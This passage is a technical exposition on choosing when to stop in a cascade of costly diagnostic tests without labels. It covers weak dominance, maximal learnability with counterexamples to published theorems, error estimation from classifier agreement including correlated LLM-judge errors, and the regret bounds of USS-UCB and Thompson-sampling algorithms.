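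The selector starts with test 1. Test 2 costs 0.10 more, and the two tests disagree on at least 0.1038 of patients, the difference between their error rates, so test 1 doesn't qualify. Test 2 doesn't qualify either, because the extra cost of test 3 is no greater than the rate at which tests 2 and 3 disagree. The selector returns test 3, and the clinic loses about 0.056 more per patient than it would with test 2. Over the 10,000 rounds of Verma's simulations, the regret would be about 560. He reports that his algorithm's regret is linear on this instance.

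Test 3 doesn't have to make many mistakes to cause this. The gap between tests 2 and 3 is 0.056, so the condition fails once test 3 is wrong and test 2 is right for 2.8% of patients, which is half the gap. Test 3 violates the condition even though its error rate is less than half that of test 2.

Either a lower or a sufficiently higher cost for test 3 would make weak dominance hold in the fifth instance. At a cumulative cost of 0.35, test 3 would itself be optimal, and the condition would hold automatically. Verma's second instance shows how high the cost would need to be otherwise. It has the same three tests, with cumulative costs of 0.05, 0.10 and 0.53. Test 2 is again optimal, and its cumulative cost is 0.43 below that of test 3. Verma marks weak dominance as satisfied, so the two tests must disagree on less than 43% of patients. Raising the cumulative cost of test 3 from 0.41 to 0.63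 in the fifth instance would therefore be enough.

### A condition for every context

So far the clinic has looked for one stopping point for all patients. But it may know a patient's age or symptoms before testing begins, and the best stopping point may depend on them. Hanawal and colleagues sketched a version of the conditions for this case, and Verma, Szepesvári and colleagues developed it in *Online Algorithm for Unsupervised Sequential Selection with Contextual Information* (2020).

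The information about a patient is the context x. Prices are the same for everyone, but error rates and disagreement probabilities now depend on x, and so does the optimal test i(x). An instance satisfies **contextual weak dominance** if, for every context x and every test j after i(x),

C_j − C_i(x) > P(tests i(x) and j disagree, given x).

The selector and its proof carry over, applied to each context separately.

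This is stricter because the condition can hold on average and still fail in one group. Suppose that test 2 costs 0.2 more than test 1. Among the 80% of patients at low risk, the tests disagree on 5%. Among the 20% at high risk, they disagree on 50%, and test 2 is right in 60% of those disagreements.

| | Low risk | High risk | All patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.14 |
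| Greatest possible gain from test 2 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.14 |
| Actual gain from test 2 | at most 0.05 | 0.10 | at most 0.06 |
| Weak dominance at an extra cost of 0.2 | holds | fails | holds |

Test 1 is the best choice in both groups. A clinic that ignores risk sees a disagreement of 0.14, which is less than 0.2, and correctly stops at test 1. A clinic that applies the selector to each group sends every high-risk patient on to test 2 and loses 0.1 on each of them.

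Weak dominance can also hold in every context but fail for the population as a whole. Suppose the patients form two groups of equal size. In the first, the tests disagree on 50% of patients and test 2 is always right. In the second, they disagree on 15% and test 1 is always right. If test 2 costs an extra 0.2, it is optimal in the first group, test 1 is optimal in the second, and weak dominance holds in both. Over the whole population, test 2 improves accuracy by 0.175, which is less than its extra cost, so test 1 is the best single choice. Weak dominance then fails because the tests disagree at a rate of 0.325, which is more than the extra cost.

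Verma and colleagues also assume that ξ, the greatest lower bound of the margins across all contexts, is positive. This follows from weak dominance when the contexts are a handful of patient groups, but it may not when the context is continuous, such as age.

Suppose the probability of disagreement rises steadily from 0 at age 20 to 0.4 at age 80, and test 2 is always right and costs 0.2 more. Test 1 is optimal below age 50 and test 2 from 50 onwards. The condition and strong dominance both hold at every age. But the margin for test 1, 0.2 minus the probability of disagreement, shrinks to zero as the age approaches 50, so ξ is zero.

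The same happens whenever the contexts form an unbroken range, the probabilities vary continuously, and the optimal test changes within the range. At the point of change, the earlier and later tests tie, so the extra cost equals the gain in accuracy, which is never more than the disagreement. Close to that point, on the side where the earlier test is optimal, the margin must therefore be close to zero or negative. A positive ξ thus allows the optimal test to vary with context only if the contexts fall into separate groups or the probabilities jump. Otherwise, it requires the same test to be optimal for everyone, and the clinic has no need to choose by context.

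In the age example, a wrong choice just below 50 adds almost nothing to the loss. But the published regret bound has ξ² in the denominator, so it gives no guarantee when ξ is zero.

The clinic must also estimate the probability of a disagreement for each context, but it may never see two patients with the same context. It then can't estimate these probabilities by counting disagreements, so Verma and colleagues assume a logistic model, in which the log-odds of a disagreement are a linear function of known features of the context. Unlike weak dominance, this assumption is about observable quantities, so the clinic can check it against its own records.

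If only some contexts violate the condition, the harm is limited to the patients who have them. Verma shows that if a share v of patients have such contexts, the regret after n patients is at most the sum of two terms. The first is (1 − v) times the regret the algorithm would have if all contexts satisfied the condition, and the second is vn times the largest possible loss from a wrong choice. With 5% of patients affected and a largest loss of 0.1, the second term is 50 after 10,000 patients and 5,000 after a million.

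## What "maximally learnable" means

Weak dominance is enough for a clinic to learn where to stop. Hanawal and colleagues argued in 2016 that the condition cannot be loosened, because the instances that satisfy it form a maximal learnable class. Verma and colleagues take this to mean that "any further relaxation of this property renders the problems unlearnable". Their description omits a restriction in the 2016 theorem that matters when there are three or more tests.

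### A class that cannot grow

A class of instances is **maximally learnable** if it is learnable and no strictly larger class is. This depends on the pool of instances being considered, which might include every cascade, with tests in any order of accuracy, or only cascades in which error rates fall from each test to the next.

A maximal class can be of little use. Suppose the pool contains tests in any order, with strictly rising cumulative costs. A clinic that always stops at test 1 has zero regret on the class of all instances in which test 1 is optimal.

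Suppose we add any instance in which test 1 is not optimal. The class already contains a twin with the same costs and the same test outputs, in which the true diagnosis always equals the output of test 1. In the twin, test 1 never makes a mistake and every other test costs more, so test 1 is the only optimal choice. Stopping at test 1 therefore adds regret in the added instance, and stopping at any other test adds regret in the twin. The feedback is the same in both, so every algorithm has linear regret in at least one of them.

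This works for any instance we might add, so the class is maximal. But its rule, "never pay for a second test", is useless to a clinic whose first test is poor. Maximality means only that adding any instance would make the class unlearnable, so the clinic's own instance may still be outside it.

### The restricted theorem

Theorem 2 and Proposition 8 in the 2016 paper by Hanawal and colleagues cover only feedback distributions on which their selector is defined. For those distributions, a selector that is sound on the weakly dominant instances stops being sound if we add an instance that violates weak dominance.

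The selector is defined when some test s meets both of its requirements, which we take here with strict inequalities:

- C_j − C_s > p_sj for every later test j
- C_s − C_i < p_is for every earlier test i

At most one test can meet both requirements. If tests i and j both met them, with i before j, the first requirement would make C_j − C_i larger than the probability that the two tests disagree, and the second would make it smaller.

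We can prove the restricted result with a twin, as before, but now the selected test supplies the true diagnosis. The pool again contains tests in any order, with strictly rising costs. Take an instance that violates weak dominance and has a single best test o, and suppose the selector returns some test s for that instance's feedback.

1. **The selected test is not the best one.** If s were the best test, the first requirement would be weak dominance itself, which this instance violates. So s and o are different tests.
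2. **Build the twin.** Keep the costs and the distribution of test outputs, but let the true diagnosis always equal the output of test s. Test s then has an error rate of zero, and the error rate of any other test j is its disagreement probability with s.
3. **In the twin, s is the single best test.** A later test costs more and cannot be more accurate. An earlier test i saves C_s − C_i but adds p_is in errors, which is more than it saves by the second requirement.
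4. **The twin satisfies weak dominance.** Its best test is s, and the first requirement is what weak dominance demands of s.
5. **Compare the regrets.** The two instances have different best tests, so every test has a positive gap in at least one of them. As they also have the same feedback, every algorithm has linear regret in at least one of the two.

The class of weakly dominant instances already contains the twin, so adding the other instance makes the class unlearnable. For example, world A is the twin of world B, and the selector returns test 2 for their shared feedback.

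The proof also shows that, wherever the selector returns a test, weak dominance holds exactly when that test is the best one. The theorem therefore means that the set of problems on which the selector succeeds stops being learnable if any problem on which it fails is added. The same is true of the rule "always stop at test 1", so the case for weak dominance has to rest on another property, such as its selector never stopping too early.

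Verma and colleagues say that weak dominance "determines" learnability for tests in any order, but they prove only that the weakly dominant instances are learnable. The rest of that claim follows from the twin, as long as the selector is defined.

### A gap with three tests

In their 2019 paper, Verma and colleagues state the result without the restriction. Their Theorem 1 is that the weakly dominant instances are a maximal learnable subset of all cascades with falling error rates. They derive this directly from two theorems in the 2017 paper by Hanawal and colleagues, after excluding instances where the ratio ρ is exactly 1. But the selector can also be undefined on an instance's feedback, and then there may be no weakly dominant twin.

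Here is an instance of this kind, with three tests at cumulative costs of 0, 0.2 and 0.3.

| Outputs | Share of patients | Which tests are right |
|---|---|---|
| All three agree | 60% | All three |
| Test 1 differs from the other two | 10% | Tests 2 and 3 |
| Test 2 differs from the other two | 20% | Test 2 for half of them, tests 1 and 3 for the other half |
| Test 3 differs from the other two | 10% | Test 3 |

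Adding up the mistakes gives error rates of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The expected losses are 0.3, 0.4 and 0.4, so test 1 is optimal, with an expected loss 0.1 lower than the other two.

The clinic sees only the first two columns. From these it can work out that tests 1 and 2 disagree on 30% of patients, tests 2 and 3 on 30%, and tests 1 and 3 on 20%. No test meets both of the selector's requirements:

- Test 1 fails because test 2 costs only 0.2 more, and they disagree on 0.3.
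- Test 2 fails because test 3 costs only 0.1 more, and they disagree on 0.3.
- Test 3 fails because it costs 0.3 more than test 1, and they disagree on only 0.2.

No weakly dominant instance can have this feedback. If test 1 or test 2 were the best test, weak dominance would require the inequalities that have just failed. Test 3 can't be the best test, because it corrects at most 20% of test 1's results and costs 0.3 more.

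We can therefore add this instance to the weakly dominant ones and still learn them all with one algorithm. The algorithm runs all three tests on a small and shrinking share of patients to estimate the disagreement probabilities. For everyone else, it stops at test 1 if the costs are 0, 0.2 and 0.3 and all three estimates are within 0.05 of the values above. Otherwise it uses the ordinary selector.

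In the added instance, the estimates eventually stay within 0.05 of the three true disagreement probabilities, and the algorithm settles on test 1. In a weakly dominant instance with the same costs, at least one of these probabilities differs from its value in the added instance by 0.1 or more. If test 1 is optimal, it disagrees with test 2 with probability below 0.2. If test 2 is optimal, it disagrees with test 3 with probability below 0.1. If test 3 is optimal, it disagrees with test 1 with probability at least 0.3. The estimates therefore eventually stay outside the range, and the new rule does no harm.

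The enlarged class is learnable and strictly larger than the class of weakly dominant instances. Error rates fall in the added instance, so it belongs to the 2019 pool. Theorem 1 is therefore false as stated, but true with the right restrictions. Every inequality in the example still holds after small changes to the prices or probabilities, so the example doesn't depend on their exact values.

With tests in any order, we could instead have added a different instance with the same feedback, in which test 2 is always right. The expected losses are then 0.3, 0.2 and 0.6, so test 2 is optimal. We can extend the class of weakly dominant instances with either instance and keep it learnable, but not with both, because no algorithm could tell the two apart.

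With two tests there is no such gap. The selector returns one of them unless the extra cost exactly equals the disagreement probability.

### Falling error rates open a second gap

In the proof's twin, test s is perfect, but later tests may be imperfect. If the pool contains only cascades whose error rates fall from one test to the next, as Hanawal and colleagues assume, the twin may not be in the pool. Without the twin, the class can be enlarged even where the selector returns a test.

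Suppose that three tests have cumulative costs of 0, 0.2 and 0.5. All three agree on 70% of patients. Test 2 differs from the other two on 20%, and tests 1 and 3 each differ from the other two on 5%. The selector returns test 2. Tests 2 and 3 disagree on 25% of patients, which is less than the extra 0.3 that test 3 costs. Tests 1 and 2 also disagree on 25%, which is more than the extra 0.2 that test 2 costs.

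But test 2 can't be the best choice if error rates fall. Test 3 is then at least as accurate as test 2, so test 2 improves on test 1 by no more than test 3 does. Test 3 disagrees with test 1 on only 10% of patients, so it lowers the error rate by at most 0.1, which is too little to justify an extra cost of 0.2. Test 1 is therefore optimal in every instance with this feedback and falling error rates, and all of these instances violate weak dominance. One of them has error rates of 0.20, 0.15 and 0.10.

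We can add all of them by the same method, with a rule that stops at test 1 when the estimates are close to these values. So with three or more tests, the restricted theorem needs a pool that allows tests in any order. With two tests this problem doesn't arise, because the twin that matters is one in which test 2 is always right, and its error rates fall.

A clinic that knows the order of its tests can sometimes improve on the selector, because knowing the order rules out some of the twins that would otherwise prevent the class from growing.

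### What a simulation can show

Verma and colleagues also tested maximality by simulation. They changed the prices in steps so that the margin ξ went from negative to positive while the same test stayed optimal. They averaged the results over 100 runs of 10,000 rounds each. While the margin was negative, their algorithm converged on a suboptimal test, and its regret grew as that test's price rose. The regret changed abruptly when the margin reached zero.

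This is good evidence about their algorithm, which follows the selector, but it can't show that every other algorithm would fail too, as maximality requires. In the first gap example, their algorithm would eventually use test 3 for nearly everyone, because it falls back on the last test when no test meets both requirements. Its regret would approach 0.1 per patient, or about 1,000 over 10,000 patients. The algorithm with the extra rule has sublinear regret on the same instance.

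### Independent errors

There is no largest learnable class, one that contains all the others, because world A and world B are each learnable alone but no learnable class contains both. So even where weak dominance is maximal, other assumptions may allow learning in instances that violate weak dominance. The best-known such assumption is that the tests make their mistakes independently.

Suppose that the errors of the tests are independent of each other and of the true diagnosis, and that every error rate is below one half. This is a stricter version of the conditional independence used in medical statistics, since each test must also err equally often among the ill and the healthy. Two yes-or-no tests disagree when exactly one of them is wrong, so

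p_ij = γ_i(1 − γ_j) + γ_j(1 − γ_i).

Doubling this and subtracting it from 1 gives a product:

1 − 2p_ij = (1 − 2γ_i)(1 − 2γ_j).

With two tests, this is one equation with two unknowns. With three tests, there are three equations and three unknowns, and multiplying two of the equations and dividing by the third leaves only one error rate:

(1 − 2γ_1)² = (1 − 2p_12)(1 − 2p_13) / (1 − 2p_23).

Platanios, Blum and Mitchell published this solution in *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data* (2014), expressed in terms of how often classifiers agree. Requiring error rates below one half rules out the solution with every diagnosis reversed, so 1 − 2γ_1 is the positive square root.

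A clinic with at least three tests can therefore learn under this assumption. It estimates the disagreement probabilities as before, computes the error rates and chooses the test with the smallest expected loss. Once there are enough data, small mistakes in the estimated probabilities cause only small mistakes in the error rates, so the class is learnable.

The amount of data needed depends on the tests. The formula for γ_1 divides by 1 − 2p_23, which is only 0.01 if tests 2 and 3 are each wrong for 45% of patients. Misjudging p_23 by half a percentage point could then double this number or reduce it to zero.

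### Two learnable classes that conflict

Suppose three tests make independent errors at rates of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, with cumulative costs of 0, 0.15 and 0.25. By the formula, tests 1 and 2 disagree on 38% of patients, tests 1 and 3 on 34%, and tests 2 and 3 on 26%. In the twin, the tests give the same outputs, but test 3 is always right.

| | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cumulative cost | 0 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
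| Error rate with independent errors | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Expected loss with independent errors | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Error rate in the twin | 0.34 | 0.26 | 0 |
| Expected loss in the twin | 0.34 | 0.41 | 0.25 |

With independent errors, test 1 is optimal. Weak dominance fails, since test 2 costs 0.15 more than test 1 and disagrees with it on 38% of patients. In the twin, test 3 is optimal, and weak dominance holds because no test comes after test 3. The errors in the twin are not independent, since tests 1 and 2 are both wrong for 11% of patients, and that figure would be about 9% if they were.

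The instances with independent errors form a learnable class, and so do the weakly dominant instances. The union of the two classes is not learnable, because it contains both instances in the table, which produce identical feedback. Whichever test a clinic chooses for a patient, the sum of the clinic's regrets in the two instances grows by at least 0.05. After 10,000 patients the sum is at least 500, so the clinic's regret is at least 250 in one of the instances.

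Weak dominance is thus not necessary for learning. A clinic that knows its tests err independently can learn to stop at test 1, although weak dominance fails. But it is not enough for a clinic to assume that either weak dominance or independence holds. If it follows the weak-dominance selector and the errors are independent, it runs test 3 and loses 0.05 more per patient than it should. If it uses the independence formula and is really in the twin, it stops at test 1 and loses 0.09 more. Its test results are the same in both cases, so it has to choose between the two assumptions using knowledge of how the tests work.

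### From independence to least dependence

Independence has been used in this role for much longer than weak dominance. Nearly four decades before the 2016 paper, Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, estimated the error rates of the people who compile patient records, without knowing the patients' true responses. Their model assumes that observers err independently once the true answer is given. The EM algorithm alternates between using the current error rates to calculate how likely each possible true answer is and using those probabilities to re-estimate the error rates. Dawid and Skene call the procedure "slow but sure".

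Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger (2014), in *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data*, use the covariance between classifiers, a measure of how much their outputs vary together. Under the paper's independence assumptions, each classifier has a number such that the covariance of any two different classifiers is the product of their numbers. Three classifiers therefore give three equations in three unknowns, as in the clinic's formula. They prove that, if the independence assumptions hold, their estimates converge to the true accuracies as the amount of unlabelled data grows.

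Platanios and colleagues tried to avoid assuming full independence. They treat every joint error rate, such as the probability that classifiers 1 and 2 are both wrong, as a separate unknown. N classifiers give 2^N − 1 unknowns but only 2^N − N − 1 agreement rates, so infinitely many sets of error rates fit the data. (For yes-or-no outputs, some agreement rates follow from others, so the gap is even larger.) In their main method, they choose the set that fits the data with the least dependence between errors.

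Preferring the least dependence is an assumption about the hidden part of the problem. In the example with the twin, error rates of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 fit the results with no dependence, so the method would report them in both instances. The clinic would then stop at test 1 in both, which would be wrong in the twin.

Platanios and colleagues mention that one could also find the most optimistic estimates by minimising the sum of the squared error rates. For the same results, this gives rates of 0.23, 0.15 and 0.11. Including the twin's rates of 0.34, 0.26 and 0, the clinic now has three sets of error rates that fit its data perfectly.

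The preference for low dependence can work well in practice. Platanios and colleagues tested it on NELL, a system that sorts noun phrases into categories such as rivers or drugs. NELL has several classifiers that use different evidence, such as a phrase's spelling or the verbs that occur with it. The researchers checked the estimates against about 20,000 labelled examples in each of 15 categories. The formula for independent errors, applied to three classifiers, missed the true error rates by 2.8 percentage points on average and gave some impossible values. The least-dependence method, applied to four classifiers, missed by 0.5 points on average.

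The errors were larger on a second dataset, where the classifiers used a brain scan to decide which of two story passages a person had been reading. The least-dependence estimates were off by 4.4 points on average with eight classifiers, and by 11 points with four. The four-classifier estimates would be of little use to a clinic choosing between tests whose expected losses differ by 5 points.

Known facts about the labels can also replace independence. *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data* (Platanios, Poon and colleagues, 2017), a later paper with the same main title, considers several classification problems with logical constraints between them. If an item can belong to only one of two categories and classifiers put it in both, at least one classifier must be wrong. In terms of partial monitoring, the constraint removes some of the possible outcomes, as strong dominance does, and some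 of the remaining mistakes can be detected. On four real datasets, the estimates were within a few percentage points of the true accuracy.

### When errors are shared

NELL's developers had tried to make its classifiers' errors independent. Platanios and colleagues measured how far the joint error rates departed from what independence predicts, on a scale where zero means independence, and found an average of 8.18. A joint error rate lower than predicted can add at most 1 to this measure, so an average this high means that the joint error rates were often many times higher than independence predicts.

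Language models used as judges show the same problem. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families, released in 2024 and 2025, whether the first sentence in each of 1,000 pairs implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. Kohli took the majority answer of 100 people as correct.

Each of the nine models was wrong on 28% to 36% of the pairs. If their errors had been independent, all nine would have misjudged fewer than one pair, but they all misjudged 51. The majority vote was right on 72% of the pairs, while a simulation with independent errors predicted about 94%. The simulation allowed for differences in difficulty between pairs, so shared difficulty explains only a small part of the shortfall. By a standard formula for correlated data, the nine models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. In a separate task with only two possible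 answers, they were equivalent to about 2.5.

Kohli tried Dawid and Skene's method and votes weighted by accuracy, but they closed at most 11% of the gap, even with access to the correct answers. Kohli wanted to combine the judges' answers, whereas the clinic wants to choose one test, but both the simulation and the clinic's formula rely on errors being independent.

Adding more judges doesn't necessarily help either. In *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026) analyse judges who are each right more often than not but sometimes agree on the wrong answer in large numbers. They prove that a method that treats the judges as independent can keep getting a fixed share of answers wrong however many judges there are, even if it uses every judge's exact error rates. With enough judges, the best possible method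 makes almost no mistakes, but using it requires knowing how the judges' votes depend on one another.

Shared errors can reverse a clinic's ranking of the tests. Suppose tests 1 and 2 use the same measurements. They are wrong together for 15% of patients, and each is wrong alone for another 5%. Test 3 works differently and is wrong for 5% of patients, independently of the others. Tests 1 and 2 then disagree on 10% of patients, while test 3 disagrees with each of them on 23%.

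| | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True error rate | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Error rate by the independence formula | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Cumulative cost | 0 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| True expected loss | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.15 |

The formula counts agreement between the first two tests as evidence that both are accurate, and attributes the disagreements to test 3. A clinic that relied on the formula would stop at test 1, although test 3 is better by 0.05. The clinic might have no way of discovering this mistake. If half of the patients are ill and errors are equally common among the ill and the healthy, three independent tests with the error rates in the second row would produce exactly the same results.

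In this case, the weak-dominance selector correctly returns test 3, the best of the three. It rejects test 1 because test 2 costs 0.05 more and gives a different result for 10% of patients. It rejects test 2 because test 3 costs 0.05 more and gives a different result for 23%.

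## Algorithms under weak dominance

A clinic that knows every disagreement probability can use the weak-dominance selector to find the best test. In practice, it has to estimate these probabilities from its patients, which requires running later tests that may not be worth their price. With every new patient, the clinic must decide whether it has enough evidence to stop running them.

### A record for every pair of tests

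Under strong dominance, Hanawal and colleagues use Algorithm 1, which records only how often each test disagrees with test 1. The weak-dominance selector also needs to know how often the other tests disagree with each other. If tests 2 and 3 each disagree with test 1 on 30% of patients, they may disagree with each other on anywhere from 0% to 60%. Suppose test 3 costs 0.4 more than test 2. Test 2 then qualifies if the two disagree on 30% of patients, but not if they disagree on 50%, and the clinic can't distinguish these cases using only comparisons with test 1.

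The clinic therefore needs a record for every pair of tests, which means 3 records for three tests and 45 for ten. It can keep these records by comparing all the outputs it has already paid for, so it doesn't have to run extra tests. With three tests, it learns the following.

| Clinic stops at | Pairs it can compare |
|---|---|
| Test 1 | None |
| Test 2 | 1 and 2 |
| Test 3 | 1 and 2, 1 and 3, 2 and 3 |

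### Stopping early cuts off the evidence

In world A, the two tests disagree on 30% of patients, and test 2 is always right but costs 0.2 more. This instance satisfies weak dominance. Suppose the clinic runs both tests on its first patient, and from then on stops at test 1 whenever its estimate of the disagreement probability is below 0.2.

There is a 70% chance that the tests agree on the first patient. If they do, the estimate is zero, so the clinic stops at test 1 for the second patient. Without output from test 2, the estimate stays at zero, and the clinic never runs test 2 again. It loses 0.1 on each patient, so the expected regret is at least 0.07 per patient, or about 700 after 10,000 patients.

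If a clinic instead runs test 2 when it shouldn't, each run gives it another comparison, which improves its estimate until it can stop. An algorithm should therefore keep testing when in doubt.

The usual way to do this is to replace the estimate with an upper confidence bound, a value that the true probability is unlikely to exceed. For patient t, the bound is

(share of disagreements so far) + √(α log t / N),

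where N is the number of earlier patients on whom the clinic ran both tests, and α is a constant that sets how cautious the clinic is. The clinic stops only if the bound is below the extra cost. With α = 1 in world A, it would need about 120 patients in a row without a single disagreement before it stopped at test 1, and the chance of that is less than one in 10^18.

While the clinic stops at test 1, N stays the same but log t keeps growing, so the bound slowly rises. If the clinic has stopped too early, the bound eventually exceeds the extra cost and the clinic runs test 2 again.

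Verma warns against subtracting the confidence term instead of adding it. A clinic that wrongly stopped at test 1 would then subtract more as time passed, without getting new data, and would never correct the mistake.

### Algorithm 2 and USS-UCB

Hanawal and colleagues proposed the first method of this kind in 2016, as their Algorithm 2.

1. Run all K tests on the first patient.
2. For every pair of tests, store the share of patients on whom they disagreed. For every test, store the number of patients on whom the clinic ran it.
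3. For each new patient, compute the upper confidence bound for every pair, with α = 1.5.
4. Stop at the first test for which the extra cost of every later test is at least the bound for that pair. If there is no such test, run all K.
5. Update the records for all pairs among the tests just run.

They called this a heuristic and gave no regret guarantee for it, because their version of weak dominance is not uniformly learnable. That rules out a single bound for all instances, but a guarantee for each fixed instance was still possible. In 2019, Verma and colleagues proved such a guarantee for a closely related algorithm, USS-UCB (unsupervised sensor selection, upper confidence bound).

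USS-UCB counts the comparisons and disagreements for each pair of tests. It uses the same bound as Algorithm 2, with α unspecified, and also applies the selector's second requirement, that a test's extra cost over each earlier test be no more than the upper bound on their disagreement. If no test meets both requirements, the clinic runs all K tests.

With three tests, the second requirement almost never changes the choice. Suppose test 2 meets the first requirement but fails the second. Then the extra cost of test 2 over test 1 exceeds the bound for tests 1 and 2, and the extra cost of test 3 over test 2 exceeds the bound for tests 2 and 3. The extra cost of test 3 over test 1 therefore exceeds the sum of these two bounds. That sum is nearly always larger than the bound for tests 1 and 3, because whenever tests 1 and 3 disagree, test 2 must disagree with one of them. Test 1 would therefore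 have qualified already. So for three tests and the same α, USS-UCB and Algorithm 2 make nearly the same choices, and the main advance in 2019 was the proof.

### What the regret bound depends on

On a fixed weakly dominant instance with margin ξ, the regret of USS-UCB after n patients is of order

Σ_j (gap of test j) · log n / ξ²,

where the sum runs over the tests after the optimal one. The following example shows where each factor comes from. In worlds A and B, the two tests disagree on 30% of patients. If test 2 costs 0.4 more, test 1 is optimal in both worlds, and the margin is 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1.

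| | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss at test 1, excluding C_1 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Expected loss at test 2, excluding C_1 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Gap of test 2 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Margin | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Uses of test 2 in 10,000 patients, approximately | 920 | 920 |
| Regret, approximately | 92 | 276 |

The clinic keeps running test 2 until the confidence term √(log n / N) falls below the margin, which takes N = 100 log n patients, or about 920 out of 10,000. N grows with log n because the clinic has to be more certain when there are more patients. Halving the margin quadruples N. N is the same in both worlds because it depends only on what the clinic can see. Each unnecessary use of test 2 adds the gap to the regret, and the gap depends on hidden mistakes.

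The rough calculation leaves out random error in the estimates. The published bound includes it, and with α = 1 it limits test 2 to about 1,350 uses, for a regret of about 135 in world A and 406 in world B. Under strong dominance, the margin of each later test equals its gap, so one factor cancels, leaving log n divided by the gap.

Tests before the optimal one add only a constant number of wrong stops. The clinic can stop too early only if the upper bound has fallen well below the true probability, and with α = 1 the chance of this happening shrinks like 1/t². In world A at an extra cost of 0.2, where test 2 is optimal and disagreement exceeds the extra cost by 0.1, the bound on wrong stops at test 1 is about 82, however many patients there are.

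### Thompson sampling

Thompson sampling is a Bayesian method that explores by randomly drawing a plausible value for each unknown quantity and acting as if the draws were correct. *Thompson Sampling for Unsupervised Sequential Selection* (Verma, Hanawal and Hemachandra, 2020) adapts it to the cascade as USS-TS.

For each pair of tests, USS-TS counts the agreements and disagreements and uses these counts to form a beta distribution, a distribution over numbers between 0 and 1. Before any data, all values are equally likely. After 3 disagreements and 7 agreements, the distribution is broad, with a mean of one third. After 300 disagreements and 700 agreements, nearly all its weight is close to 0.3.

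For each patient, the clinic starts with test 1 and draws a probability that test 1 disagrees with each later test. If the extra cost of each later test is greater than the probability drawn for it, the clinic stops. Otherwise it runs test 2, makes new draws for test 2 with each later test, and continues until a test meets this condition or it reaches test K. It then updates the counts for all pairs among the tests it has run. A pair with few comparisons has a broad distribution, so the clinic often draws a high probability and runs further tests. This happens less often as data accumulate.

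The bound for USS-TS replaces ξ² with the Kullback–Leibler divergence between p, the true disagreement probability, and p + ξ. This divergence measures more precisely how easily the two probabilities can be told apart, and it is always at least 2ξ². In the example above, with p = 0.3 and ξ = 0.1, the main term allows about 430 unnecessary uses of test 2 in 10,000 patients, compared with 920 for USS-UCB. If the tests disagreed on only 1% of patients and the margin were still 0.1, the main term would allow only about 110, because rare events vary less from sample to sample and so fewer comparisons are needed.

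### The transitivity assumption

The bound for USS-TS also requires an assumption called transitivity. In each round, the algorithm prefers the later of any two tests if the number drawn for that pair is at least the extra cost, and the earlier one otherwise. Transitivity means that if the algorithm prefers test a to test b and test b to test c, it also prefers a to c.

The proof requires transitivity to count how often the clinic stops at some test j after the optimal one. Without it, the optimal test may have failed because of a comparison with a different test, and the stop at j would then give no information about how j compares with the optimal test.

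With three or more tests, however, the algorithm's preferences can be intransitive in any round unless neighbouring tests differ in cost by 1 or more. The algorithm draws each number independently from a beta distribution, which can produce any value between 0 and 1, so there is some chance that it prefers test 2 to test 1, test 3 to test 2, and test 1 to test 3.

The published proof for USS-UCB uses the same step without stating the assumption, and there the step can fail badly. Suppose tests 1 and 3 are always right, test 2 is wrong for 30% of patients, and the cumulative costs are 0, 0.31 and 0.6. Then test 1 is optimal and weak dominance holds, with a margin of 0.01 against test 2 and 0.6 against test 3.

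USS-UCB with α = 1 behaves as follows over 10,000 patients.

- Test 1 does not qualify, because the clinic would need more than 90,000 comparisons to be sure that its disagreement with test 2 is below 0.31.
- Test 2 does not qualify, because test 3 costs only 0.29 more and they disagree on 30% of patients.
- The clinic therefore runs test 3 on practically everyone, for a regret of about 6,000.

The published bound uses a separate margin for each later test. For test 3 that margin is 0.6, so the bound would allow only about 39 uses of the test. We can repair the bound by using the smallest margin, ξ, for every test, as in the earlier formula. Each time the clinic runs all three tests, it also compares tests 1 and 2, so it can be unsure about that pair only roughly log n / ξ² times.

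### Simulations with three tests

Verma's thesis evaluates the algorithms on one synthetic dataset and two medical ones, each with three tests. In the medical data, each test is a logistic classifier, a statistical model that predicts the diagnosis from a patient's measurements. Each classifier after the first uses all the measurements the previous one used, plus more.

| Dataset | Records | Error rate of test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 |
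|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | Simulated | 0.394 | 0.290 | 0.136 |
| PIMA Diabetes | 768 | 0.310 | 0.233 | 0.228 |
| Heart Disease | 297 | 0.293 | 0.203 | 0.148 |

Verma made five problem instances from each dataset, each with its own list of prices. Each simulation lasted 10,000 rounds, and he averaged the regret over 100 repetitions. He used the true labels, which the algorithms never saw, to compute the regret and find the optimal test. He then checked weak dominance with the disagreement rates estimated over the 10,000 rounds.

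He reports that USS-TS has sublinear regret on instances 1 to 4, which he marks as satisfying weak dominance, and linear regret on instance 5, which he marks as violating it. The theory predicts this, and on instance 5, which is synthetic, the selector itself returns the wrong test.

One of the heart-disease entries must be wrong, though. Test 3 costs 0.145 more than test 2 in the second instance, which Verma marks as satisfying weak dominance, and 0.15 more in the fifth, which he marks as failing it. Test 2 is optimal in both instances, and the classifiers are the same, so they disagree with the same probability. With these unchanged, raising the cost of test 3 can't make weak dominance fail.

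For some of the other instances, 10,000 rounds are too few to show much. In the fourth diabetes instance, the expected losses of tests 2 and 3 differ by 0.0002, so confusing them in every round would add only 2 to the regret. In the second, test 2 is optimal and test 3 costs 0.019 more. Their error rates differ by 0.005, so they must disagree on at least 0.5% of patients, and the margin is at most 0.019 − 0.005 = 0.014. Even at that margin, USS-UCB with α = 0.5 would need about 24,000 comparisons before it could stop at test 2. Its regret would therefore rise linearly throughout the simulation, even though the instance is learnable.

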